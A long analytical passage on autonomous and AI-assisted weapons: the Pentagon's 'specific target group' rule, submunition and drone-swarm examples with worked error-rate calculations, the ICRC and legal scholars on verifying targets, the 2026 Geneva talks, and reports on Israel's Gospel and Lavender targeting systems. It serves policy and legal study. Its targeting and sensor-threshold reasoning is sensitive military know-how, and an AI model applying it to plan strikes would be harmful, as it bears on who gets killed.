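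Both kinds of weapon must be designed to allow the people who order or carry out an attack to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some of the directive's requirements make this phrase more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or request further input from the operator. But no rule requires a person to approve each strike or watch until impact, or sets a minimum amount of time or information for the decision.

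According to Tan, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. That is reasonable up to a point, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while an attack on parked vehicles may allow an hour. But the phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Without a minimum level of judgement, a reviewer has little basis for objecting that a service's weapon leaves too much to the machine.

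### Four submunitions over twelve vehicles

Some weapons use a carrier, such as an artillery shell or a bomb, to release several submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition searches for its own target. The Franco-Swedish BONUS shell releases two. Each one spins as it falls, scans the ground with its sensors and fires a metal slug through the roof of a vehicle it recognises. The directive has no clause on submunitions, but its account of weapons that lock on after launch seems to fit them. Under that account, the weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the group of vehicles and the crew has done what it can to keep other vehicles out of the sensors' view.

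Suppose a commander sends a carrier with four submunitions over a column of twelve vehicles, and the submunitions coordinate so that each hits a different one. They can strike (12 × 11 × 10 × 9)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 495 sets of four vehicles, which is about 8.95 bits of choice. The commander has accepted all 495 sets in advance without choosing among them.

If the column consists of twelve similar troop carriers, it hardly matters which four the submunitions hit. But it matters if two of the twelve are ambulances, which the law of armed conflict protects. Armies often build armoured ambulances on the same hull as troop carriers, and a painted red cross may not show up in infrared. If the sensors cannot tell the vehicles apart, the choice may be effectively random. The chance of hitting at least one ambulance would then be about 0.58, because 285 of the 495 possible sets of four vehicles include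 at least one. Of those 285 sets, 45 include both.

| Submunitions | Possible sets | Bits of choice | Chance of hitting at least one ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.58 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 495 | 8.95 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 495 | 8.95 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Eight submunitions can hit as many different sets of vehicles as four can, because choosing eight of the twelve vehicles to hit is the same as choosing four to spare. However, eight are far more likely than four to hit an ambulance. With twelve submunitions, there is only one possible set, and both ambulances are certain to be destroyed. If four submunitions cannot coordinate, some may hit the same vehicle, and the chance of hitting an ambulance falls slightly, to 1 − (10/12)⁴, or about 0.52.

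A random pick involves no discretion, so the person who ordered the attack on the column took the 58% risk. But real sensors may well select some vehicles more often than others. If they tend to select the hottest engines, and the ambulances keep their engines running to power medical equipment, the submunitions may hit both ambulances every time. A commander who knew this could predict the result, but one who didn't might think of the ambulances as two vehicles in twelve and badly underestimate the danger.

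A committee can remove names from a shortlist, but a commander who notices the ambulances before launch cannot spare them by taking them off the target list, because the submunitions cannot distinguish them from the vehicles still on it. The commander can wait until the ambulances leave, use a weapon that an operator can guide to individual vehicles, or cancel the attack.

The weapon would be semi-autonomous whether the column contained six ambulances or none, because the label depends on whether an operator picked the group, not on how much its members differ. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must still follow the law of war, including the duty to verify targets, so the label does not make the attack lawful.

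### When the formation scatters

Tan describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. Tan finds the directive unclear on whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even if the drones stay inside the area the commander sent them to search. Tan also finds it unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully.

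Tan suggests that a description such as "any armored vehicle" is probably too broad to count as a specific target group. The directive confirms this by expressly excluding general classes of target, but it does not specify when a group that qualified at launch stops qualifying.

During a 20-minute delay, a tank travelling at 30 km/h can cover 10 km, so the members of a compact formation could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose the formation has twelve tanks and the area also contains one unrelated vehicle of similar appearance for every 25 square kilometres. The circle then holds about as many unrelated vehicles as members of the formation, and a drone that attacks the first match it finds has only about an even chance of hitting one of the twelve. The unrelated vehicle might be another enemy tank, which would be a lawful target that nobody had chosen. It might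 also be a friendly tank, or a tractor that the software has mistaken for a tank.

The commander thinks of the group as "those twelve tanks", but the drones may have only a target profile, a search area and a time limit. Those instructions identify the twelve tanks only while the tanks are inside the area and nothing else there fits the profile. Once either condition fails, the same instructions describe a category of target rather than the twelve tanks.

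Scattering need not have this effect if the tanks are tracked from the moment the commander chooses the group. A reconnaissance drone might follow all twelve to their hiding places and send their positions to the swarm, which would then still be attacking the tanks the commander chose. If the tracking lapses, the swarm has to find the tanks again by description and can no longer distinguish them from other tanks of the same model.

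The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to stop or consult its operator if it cannot finish within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the commander confines the swarm to one field for five minutes and the tanks have gone, it will have to do one or the other. With a 20-kilometre square and an hour to search, it may do neither, because it can keep looking without exceeding its limits. The operator's choice of a "particular" formation therefore means less as the search area and time limit grow.

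The target group in Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, was much easier to keep together. Ukraine, which is not bound by the Pentagon's directive, used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the radio link, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact.

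Parked aircraft are unlikely to move in the last minutes of an attack, so the aircraft a drone found would probably be the ones its operator had seen. The directive would presumably count such a drone as semi-autonomous. If the link had failed before the operator chose a group, and the drone had then attacked any aircraft it recognised, it would have been acting as an autonomous weapon.

The choice among the aircraft probably mattered more to the success of the attack than to the safety of civilians. A working bomber and a derelict one may be equally far from any civilian, so a poor ranking could waste most of the drones without putting many more people in danger.

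### Judgement before launch

Michael Horowitz, who in 2023 directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, is among those who hold that people can exercise judgement when they deploy a weapon. A commander who knows what is in the area, how the weapon behaves and how long it will search has made a real decision, even without knowing which vehicle it will hit. Older weapons often allow no finer choice. A gunner who fires unguided shells at a column does not choose an individual vehicle either, and the directive does not cover unguided munitions. The shells would also endanger the two ambulances and probably anyone in the houses along the road, so submunitions that aim at vehicles may well do less harm.

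The comparison with artillery is fair about the harm caused but less reassuring about what the commander knows. An artillery officer knows that a shell cannot recognise an ambulance, and so has to consider everyone who might be in the blast area. But a commander with "smart" submunitions may assume that they will spare ambulances. Judgement at deployment is worth much less if the commander doesn't know what the sensors fail to distinguish, so its value depends heavily on testing and training.

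How much discretion the machine has also depends on the setting. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close ground combat, where soldiers must infer people's intentions from context. On this view, the directive's three examples are not equally safe, because a tank formation may drive into a town full of other vehicles, while a flight of aircraft or a flotilla will often have nothing nearby that resembles it.

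Ramos describes a human error from August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he authorised fire. It hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped, but he wants a person to make the lethal decision. A person at the scene with plenty of information can still choose wrongly, as he did, so a late decision is not always better than an early one. But an operator who decides before launch cannot respond to anything that happens afterwards, such as an ambulance joining the column.

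Human Rights Watch and other critics find the directive's scope and waivers too loose. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, and it excludes mines and cyber capabilities. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four officials who would otherwise conduct them. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, although separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. For munitions that choose within a target group, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more than the waiver, because it already frees them from the senior reviews.

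The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The department dropped the word "human" in the 2023 version, but this does not let software take over the role, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Outsiders can do little to check how the Pentagon applies these rules. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore cannot tell how loosely the services interpret "specific target group", and so cannot judge whether the exemption is too generous.

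### The 2026 dispute and the overdue revision

The AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic after the company refused contract changes that would have removed the limits.

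A ban on fully autonomous weapons may also cover less than it appears to. If the ban used the directive's definitions, it would not apply to software that chose which four of the twelve vehicles to hit, as long as an operator had picked the column.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews afterwards. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would protect US and allied forces if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

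Others saw the revision as a chance to widen the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the term "autonomous weapon system" should cover any software that can select and engage targets by commanding munitions. In a swarm, for example, a central program might assign one tank to each drone. The drones would then select nothing themselves, and an official who looked only at them might miss the program that chooses the targets.

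The 90 days ended on 3 September. Citing the Washington Post, 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the government had still not published a new version by late September. The latest public version was still the 2023 text, which defines a specific target group. Earlier in September, US and Russian diplomats at talks in Geneva had pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft UN text, including a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those safeguards, so the American position in Geneva may hint at what the revision will weaken.

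Congress is considering its own rules in the defence bill for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning because lawmakers worry about AI that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version would write the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an engagement, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association. Investigators might be able to use those records to find out why a submunition had chosen the wrong target, such as an ambulance.

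## Weapons that search for a category of target

If tanks scatter after a commander has picked them out, a drone swarm may have only a description to go by. Other weapons start with only a list of target categories, because their operators want to destroy whatever enemy radars or tanks are in an area but don't know where they are or how many there will be.

### The Harpy, the V2U and the Kargu-2

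The Harpy, which hunts for enemy radar, is the clearest example. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and Sari cites an estimate that it can search for two and a half hours. It breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. A radar crew can therefore save themselves by switching the radar off, which may suit the attacker almost as well as destroying it, because a silent radar cannot guide missiles.

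The V2U is a Russian attack drone that appeared over Ukraine in 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that it could search for and select targets by itself, using a small onboard computer built around a commercial Nvidia module. This account comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and finding a capability in the hardware does not show how often Russian crews rely on it. Russia has not published the drone's target profiles.

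The longest-running dispute concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. The panel said the drone had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning it could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had operated autonomously in that battle or that anyone had died in such an attack, though some news outlets concluded that an autonomous weapon had hunted people for the first time. The manufacturer said an operator had to order each strike. Sari adds that, even taken at face value, the panel's account does not show that the drone did the earlier steps in targeting, such as checking the intelligence or deciding what could lawfully be attacked.

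What the drones were looking for would also matter. A profile for military lorries would raise fewer legal problems than one for people, because retreating fighters may be wounded or trying to surrender.

### Matching a profile to sensor data

The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes the law of armed conflict and wants a treaty on these weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapons' sensors measure properties such as heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. Software compares the readings with a target profile and triggers a strike when they match.

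For a radar, the profile might consist of the frequency, length and spacing of its pulses, which engineers can record and store. For a tank seen by a camera, engineers usually train a model on many labelled pictures. The model scores each object for how closely it resembles a tank, and the weapon treats any score above a set threshold as a match. Nobody specifies which features the model should use, so an operator may know how often it recognised tanks in testing but not which features it relied on.

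Operators can also limit where the weapon searches, how long it searches and which types of object it may attack. The effective candidate list is then everything in that area that matches the target profile before the time runs out. It may include things the commander never meant to list.

The ICRC attaches particular importance to the type of object. A tank or a warship is a military objective "by nature", so it will very probably still be one when the weapon finds it. Other objects qualify only because of how the enemy uses them at the time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon searching for that kind of bus cannot distinguish between the two uses by the bus's shape.

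According to the ICRC, militaries already apply such limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a person who can intervene supervises nearly all of them. The ICRC also counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, because a person or vehicle sets them off by matching a very simple profile, but armies have used them with far fewer limits. Sari leaves mines out because they only react to whatever touches them and do not compare candidates.

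### The same recogniser in two places

Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of the tanks it scans and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks. Even with these low error rates, the share of its picks that are wrong depends on how many tanks and other vehicles are in the area.

Suppose a weapon's software flags 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks. Over a plain with 20 tanks and 10 other vehicles, it will on average flag 19 tanks and 0.2 other vehicles, so about 1% of its picks are mistakes. Over a town with 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will on average flag 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles. Just over half of its picks are then civilian, although the software and the instruction to attack tanks are the same.

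With *T* tanks and *N* other vehicles, the share of wrong picks is about 0.02*N*/(0.02*N* + 0.95*T*). The second row of the table adds a road across the plain, with 100 more vehicles driving past each hour during a search of two and a half hours. The last row is for the town again, but with a stricter threshold, at which the recogniser finds only 60% of tanks but wrongly flags only 0.1% of other vehicles.

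| Situation | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of picks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: 20 tanks, 10 others | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Plain with a road, after 2.5 hours: 20 tanks, 260 others | 19 | 5.2 | 21% |
| Town: 20 tanks, 1,000 civilian vehicles | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Town, stricter threshold | 12 | 1 | 8% |

In the town, the stricter threshold spares 19 civilian vehicles but misses seven more tanks. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many enemy tanks to let go to protect civilians, and that person may be an engineer who has never heard of the town. The weapon's makers would have to cut the rate of false flags a hundredfold, to 0.02%, to make it as accurate in the town as on the plain without missing more tanks.

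The 2% is also an average. If the recogniser mostly confuses tanks with excavators and combine harvesters, a test on ordinary cars will be a poor predictor of its error rate in farming country at harvest time.

A commander who orders an attack on tanks on an open plain has come close to deciding what the weapon will hit. In a town, the weapon may also hit civilian vehicles that its recogniser mistakes for tanks. Attacking a family car would be an error rather than an exercise of discretion in Dworkin's sense, because the order did not allow it. But the commander has still left it to the machine to determine who dies, and the possible targets now include cars carrying children as well as tanks.

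### When the duty to verify ends

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives and lawful to attack. Sari asks when they have met this duty if the weapon finds the target for itself.

His argument starts with the targeting cycle, which involves many rounds of selection. A weapon could in theory perform them all, but no deployed weapon has the computing power or the access to intelligence to do so. A missile aimed at one known target performs none of them. The weapons that matter legally fall in between: people choose and describe the category of target, and the machine finds individual members. Selection is therefore never fully automatic, even in an autonomous weapon.

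Sari then divides verification into four elements. The attacker must gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable that information is, and decide whether the target is lawful, which Sari calls legal characterisation. The attacker must also confirm that the object about to be struck is that same target, which Sari calls individuation.

He argues next that the duty applies to the actual object struck. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not fulfil it if the object on the sensor is a lorry. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read it the same way. When a tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges found no credible intelligence about specific targets. The bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. Danish and Norwegian military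 manuals likewise require officers to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it has been put on an approved list.

The operator therefore cannot complete the duty when activating the weapon. At that point the operator can decide that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but has no particular tank to single out. The duty continues after launch, and the machine has to perform part of it.

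The same problem affects the rule against excessive civilian harm. Nobody can weigh the expected harm against the military advantage without knowing which tank the weapon will hit and what is next to it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which would slow the attack. Software could make the judgement, though he thinks present systems can't. Or the weapon could abandon the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful in many places.

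### How two weapons divide the work

Sari compares two configurations, one based on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets in images from its camera. Normally a pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous use, in which the weapon searches an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them.

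| Element of the duty | Harpy | SPICE-250, in the more autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of radar signatures; the weapon detects signals | People define several categories; the weapon searches for objects and detects them |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon compares each signal with the library | People set the required confidence; the weapon judges each object by learned visual features |
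| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon adjusts its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, when it confirms a signal | The weapon, which also ranks targets and tracks the chosen one until impact |

The machine's share of the discretion is much larger in the second configuration, although the rows look similar. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its signal, which is what puts the radar in the category. The camera-guided weapon relies on features that only tend to go with being a lawful target, such as a tank's outline, which a tank in a museum also has. It also has to keep track of the object it chose, so it can lose one vehicle behind a building and pick up another on the far side.

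A weapon that can change its profiles as it learns raises a further concern, because the description people approved for the category would no longer apply once the profiles changed.

### The ICRC's case for deciding before launch

The ICRC, by contrast, holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, much as the rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. It reasons that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, and since they do not intervene after activation, they must make that determination beforehand.

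The operator must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make anywhere in the area while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only under tight limits. It wants a treaty that would confine these weapons to military objectives by nature, restrict how long and how widely they operate, and keep them away from civilians. The treaty would also ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

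It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and there is no agreed gesture of surrender for a machine to recognise. Even a white flag means surrender to some armies and a wish to talk to others. Ramos, the former Ranger officer, makes a similar point about a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

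Sari replies that if only people may make the legal assessments, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, because nobody can identify a particular target before the weapon has found it. The ICRC does not believe that all such weapons are unlawful. Sari also doubts that the legal work can be separated from the technical work, since a machine that compares a sensor reading with a profile is already doing part of what Article 57 demands. In his view, the article does not reserve the checking for people, so attackers may leave to a machine any part that it can do as well as the duty requires. Where people can feasibly check a target better than the machine can, they must do so, but he thinks that in some fights the disadvantages of the delay would outweigh the benefit of the check.

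### Discretion at the moment of attack

In a 2016 book chapter, *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare*, the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC avoids. They reason that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and that automated systems cannot do so.

Lieblich and Benvenisti draw on administrative law, under which an official with power over individuals must normally be willing to consider the case at hand and may not settle every case in advance by a fixed rule. A housing officer who refuses all applications from people under 25 without reading them fails in this duty, even if most of the refusals would have been right anyway. Lieblich and Benvenisti think an army's power to kill calls for at least as much care. An autonomous weapon applies choices that its programmers and operators made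 earlier, so nobody considers the person it is about to strike.

This view concerns what an attacker owes to the people affected. Better recognition software would not address it, because even software that never flagged a target wrongly would still apply a rule that someone had fixed beforehand.

### Testing the three views

The ICRC's approach gives the right answer in the town. In a similar example, the ICRC calls an attack indiscriminate if operators activate a weapon against troop carriers where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. A commander who knows to expect 20 false flags therefore cannot lawfully launch.

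The ICRC's standard is harder to defend on the plain. If the ten other vehicles are civilian, the chance that the recogniser flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An operator who must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful apparently cannot launch there either, though human gunners often take comparable risks. The ICRC could reply that it wants civilians out of the area altogether. Its standard would then work, but only because the plain would contain almost nothing that the weapon could misidentify.

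Sari is right that an assessment made before launch is not enough. If 500 cars carrying refugees drive onto the plain an hour after launch, the share of wrong picks rises from 1% to about 35%. The weapon will then stop only if it can detect the traffic or a person can call it off.

However, the example weakens his suggestion that a machine could, in some circumstances, perform all four elements. He reports that countries set different standards of certainty for an attack. Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. On the plain, 99% of flagged vehicles are tanks, which should satisfy all three countries. In the town the figure is 49%, which fails even Norway's standard. A given vehicle may get the same score in both places, because the score measures its resemblance to a tank and does not account for how many civilian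 vehicles are nearby. A threshold strict enough for the plain is therefore far too lax for the town. Engineers could have the weapon adjust its threshold for local traffic, but it would need an estimate of that traffic, most likely from the people who planned the attack.

Lieblich and Benvenisti's requirement matters most in the town, where a person looking at each target could prevent about half the strikes. On the empty plain, a person would presumably approve almost every strike. The exceptions might be a tank whose crew is surrendering, or an abandoned one with children playing on it. These cases matter, and the 95% and 2% figures do not account for them. But if a rule forbids both attacks equally, it gives a commander no reason to prefer the plain. The rule also seems hard to reconcile with long-range artillery, since a gunner cannot reconsider a shell in flight. The difference is mainly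 time, since a shell may fly for a minute while a Harpy may search for hours.

The strongest approach combines the ICRC's limits with Sari's account of how long the duty lasts. Before launch, a person has to judge the place where the weapon will search, because the place affects whether an object that matches the category is likely to be a valid target. After launch, a person or the system has to be able to notice if conditions there change. On weapons that target people, the ICRC reaches much the same position as Lieblich and Benvenisti. The example supports that position, because a count of vehicles can't show who is trying to surrender.

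### Does approving a category give meaningful control?

Many governments and campaigners call for "meaningful human control". Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, credits the phrase to Article 36, a British campaign group. Conn describes a paper for that group in which Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what such control involves, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user and the ability to intervene in time. Roff had also compiled a database of 284 deployed weapon systems, and saw a trend towards giving weapons "more things and vaguer tasks", which in practice means longer lists of target categories with looser descriptions.

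The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, setting two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand its capabilities and recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

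Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, so a weapon that acts alone for an hour could satisfy both. Approving every target on a screen may not satisfy either condition if the operator does so in two seconds.

Whether approving a category satisfies tracking depends on how well the profile fits the reasons for the attack. The commander wants to destroy tanks because they threaten friendly troops, and wants to spare civilians. The recogniser mostly behaves as these reasons require on the empty plain, but not in the town, where it keeps attacking despite the civilians around it. The Harpy does fairly well in one respect, since it breaks off when the radar goes silent and the immediate threat ends. But if the enemy puts the radar on a hospital roof, the signal is the same, and nothing in the profile responds to the patients below.

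Whether responsibility for a wrong strike can be traced to the person who approved the category depends on what that person knew. A commander who has seen how often the software wrongly flags other objects as targets, knows the local traffic and has set the search time accordingly can fairly answer for the strike. A commander who has been told only that the software "finds 95% of tanks" probably does not understand enough to meet the tracing condition. Responsibility might then trace to the officers who withheld the figures or to those who approved the weapon without adequate testing. It might also be spread across so many people that no single person understood what would happen.

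Approving only the word "tanks" therefore meets neither the tracing condition nor the tracking condition. Approving it together with a place, a time limit and a known error rate can meet the tracing condition, and meets the tracking condition to the extent that the profile can register what happens.

### The text of June 2026

Countries have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. A group of governmental experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its text of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons, combined with other technology, that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator taking part.

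The text does not define these verbs. "Engage" fairly clearly means using force against a target, but "select" and "identify" are harder to pin down, and the group has changed its mind about them several times. In May 2025 its draft said only "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting a target included identifying it. That September, delegates discussed defining identification as scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a target profile. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored "identify" as a separate function but left out the definition. Sari counts at least five meanings in the group's debates, from detecting an object to deciding that it is a lawful target.

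Under a further paragraph of the text, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people determine only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they determine the "specific target or group of targets" to be attacked. The text therefore covers a weapon sent after any enemy tank in an area, but not submunitions released over a chosen column. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction.

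The word "and" may matter more than the verbs, because a weapon is covered only if it performs all three functions by itself. Some delegations fear that a government could avoid the rules by having a person nominally perform one of the functions. If an operator in the town clicked "approve" on every vehicle that the recogniser proposed, the weapon might fall outside the text, but half its targets would still be civilian. Sari proposes returning to "select and engage", interpreting selection broadly, and asking which tasks people actually perform.

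By July the experts had a draft report. The ICRC welcomed much of it in August, including a ban on using these weapons where the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. But it also asked for a ban on targeting people, which the draft lacked, and for the return of an earlier provision that restricted the weapons to military objectives by nature.

The lost provision would help with requisitioned buses and lorries, but it would not protect the town. Tanks are military objectives by nature, so a commander could obey the restriction and still send the recogniser over 1,000 civilian vehicles. Protecting the town would require either the ban on effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit, or a rule that keeps the weapons away from civilians.

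### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report went to a review conference of the convention's member states, which ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The member states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it legally binding.

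All 128 parties to the convention have to agree, so a few can block what most want. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted it, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said that delay put civilians at risk.

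Existing law already forbids the attack on the town, if the ICRC reads it correctly. But the law sets no acceptable rate of false positives or maximum search time, and it doesn't require armies to count the civilian vehicles first, so each army has to work these out for itself. Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that countries should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where no single government would have a veto.

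## AI-generated and AI-ranked target lists in Gaza and Iran

An autonomous weapon searches for anything that fits a description people gave it. In Gaza and Iran, militaries have used software at an earlier stage, to propose or rank targets that people then approved. Such programs count as decision-support systems, so the text governments are drafting in Geneva would not cover them, however little time the officer has to approve a target.

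Roff (2014), in *The Strategic Robot Problem*, gives the main reason to worry about this arrangement. She argued that people debating "killer robots" had focused on whether a machine could spare civilians and neglected how militaries choose targets. She wrote that making target lists is "inherently strategic". An air force that lists power stations is probably trying to wear a government down, while one that lists missile launchers is trying to stop missiles. Roff concluded that handing this work to a machine would undermine the existing chain of command and make the humans redundant.

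On this view, an officer who approves entries one by one has kept the smaller part of the decision. The argument applies most fully to a machine that determines on its own what is worth attacking. The public accounts of Gaza and Iran do not describe such a machine, since people in both cases had already decided whom they were fighting and why. But software that only fills in or ranks a list can still take over much of the decision if its operators check little of its output.

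### Gospel and Lavender

Most of what is publicly known about Israel's systems comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *A Mass Assassination Factory* (November 2023) describes Habsora, or "the Gospel", which proposes buildings to attack. *Lavender* (April 2024) describes a system that proposes people to attack. The article relies on six officers who served in the war and spoke anonymously.

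Gospel mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza per year. He said a machine it activated during the war of May 2021 produced 100 per day, about 730 times the earlier rate, and the army attacked half of them. The military says Gospel makes recommendations, which an analyst compares with their own identification of the target.

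According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar features. A 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit suggests such features might include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

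People still made choices that affected who appeared on the list. They picked the training examples, and a source who had worked with the data scientists objected that the scientists had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil-defence workers. People also set the score above which a person became a target. Commanders decided how many civilian deaths to allow in each strike. In the first weeks of the war, the sources said, the limit was 15 or 20 for a strike on a junior member and more than 100 for strikes on some senior commanders.

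At one stage Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and the army then approved its general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in those roles.

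If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it even by the army's own definition. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Two hours of research on each person would have taken 74,000 hours, or about 37 years of full-time work. The army could have assigned more analysts to do this, but it would have lost much of the speed that made the system attractive.

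The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. According to the military, analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions, and officers assess the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

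Part of the disagreement may be over rules versus practice, since an army can require an independent examination that busy officers skip. According to an analysis on Just Security, operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions, but the analysis draws on press reporting and so is not independent confirmation. Publishing how long analysts spent on each name would settle much of the dispute.

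### Moving the cut-off

According to the officers, Lavender turned a category list, "members of Hamas's armed wing", into a named list of thousands of people. The names came from a score and a cut-off, and whoever set the cut-off did not need to know any of them, although readers usually assume that somebody has considered each person on a list of names.

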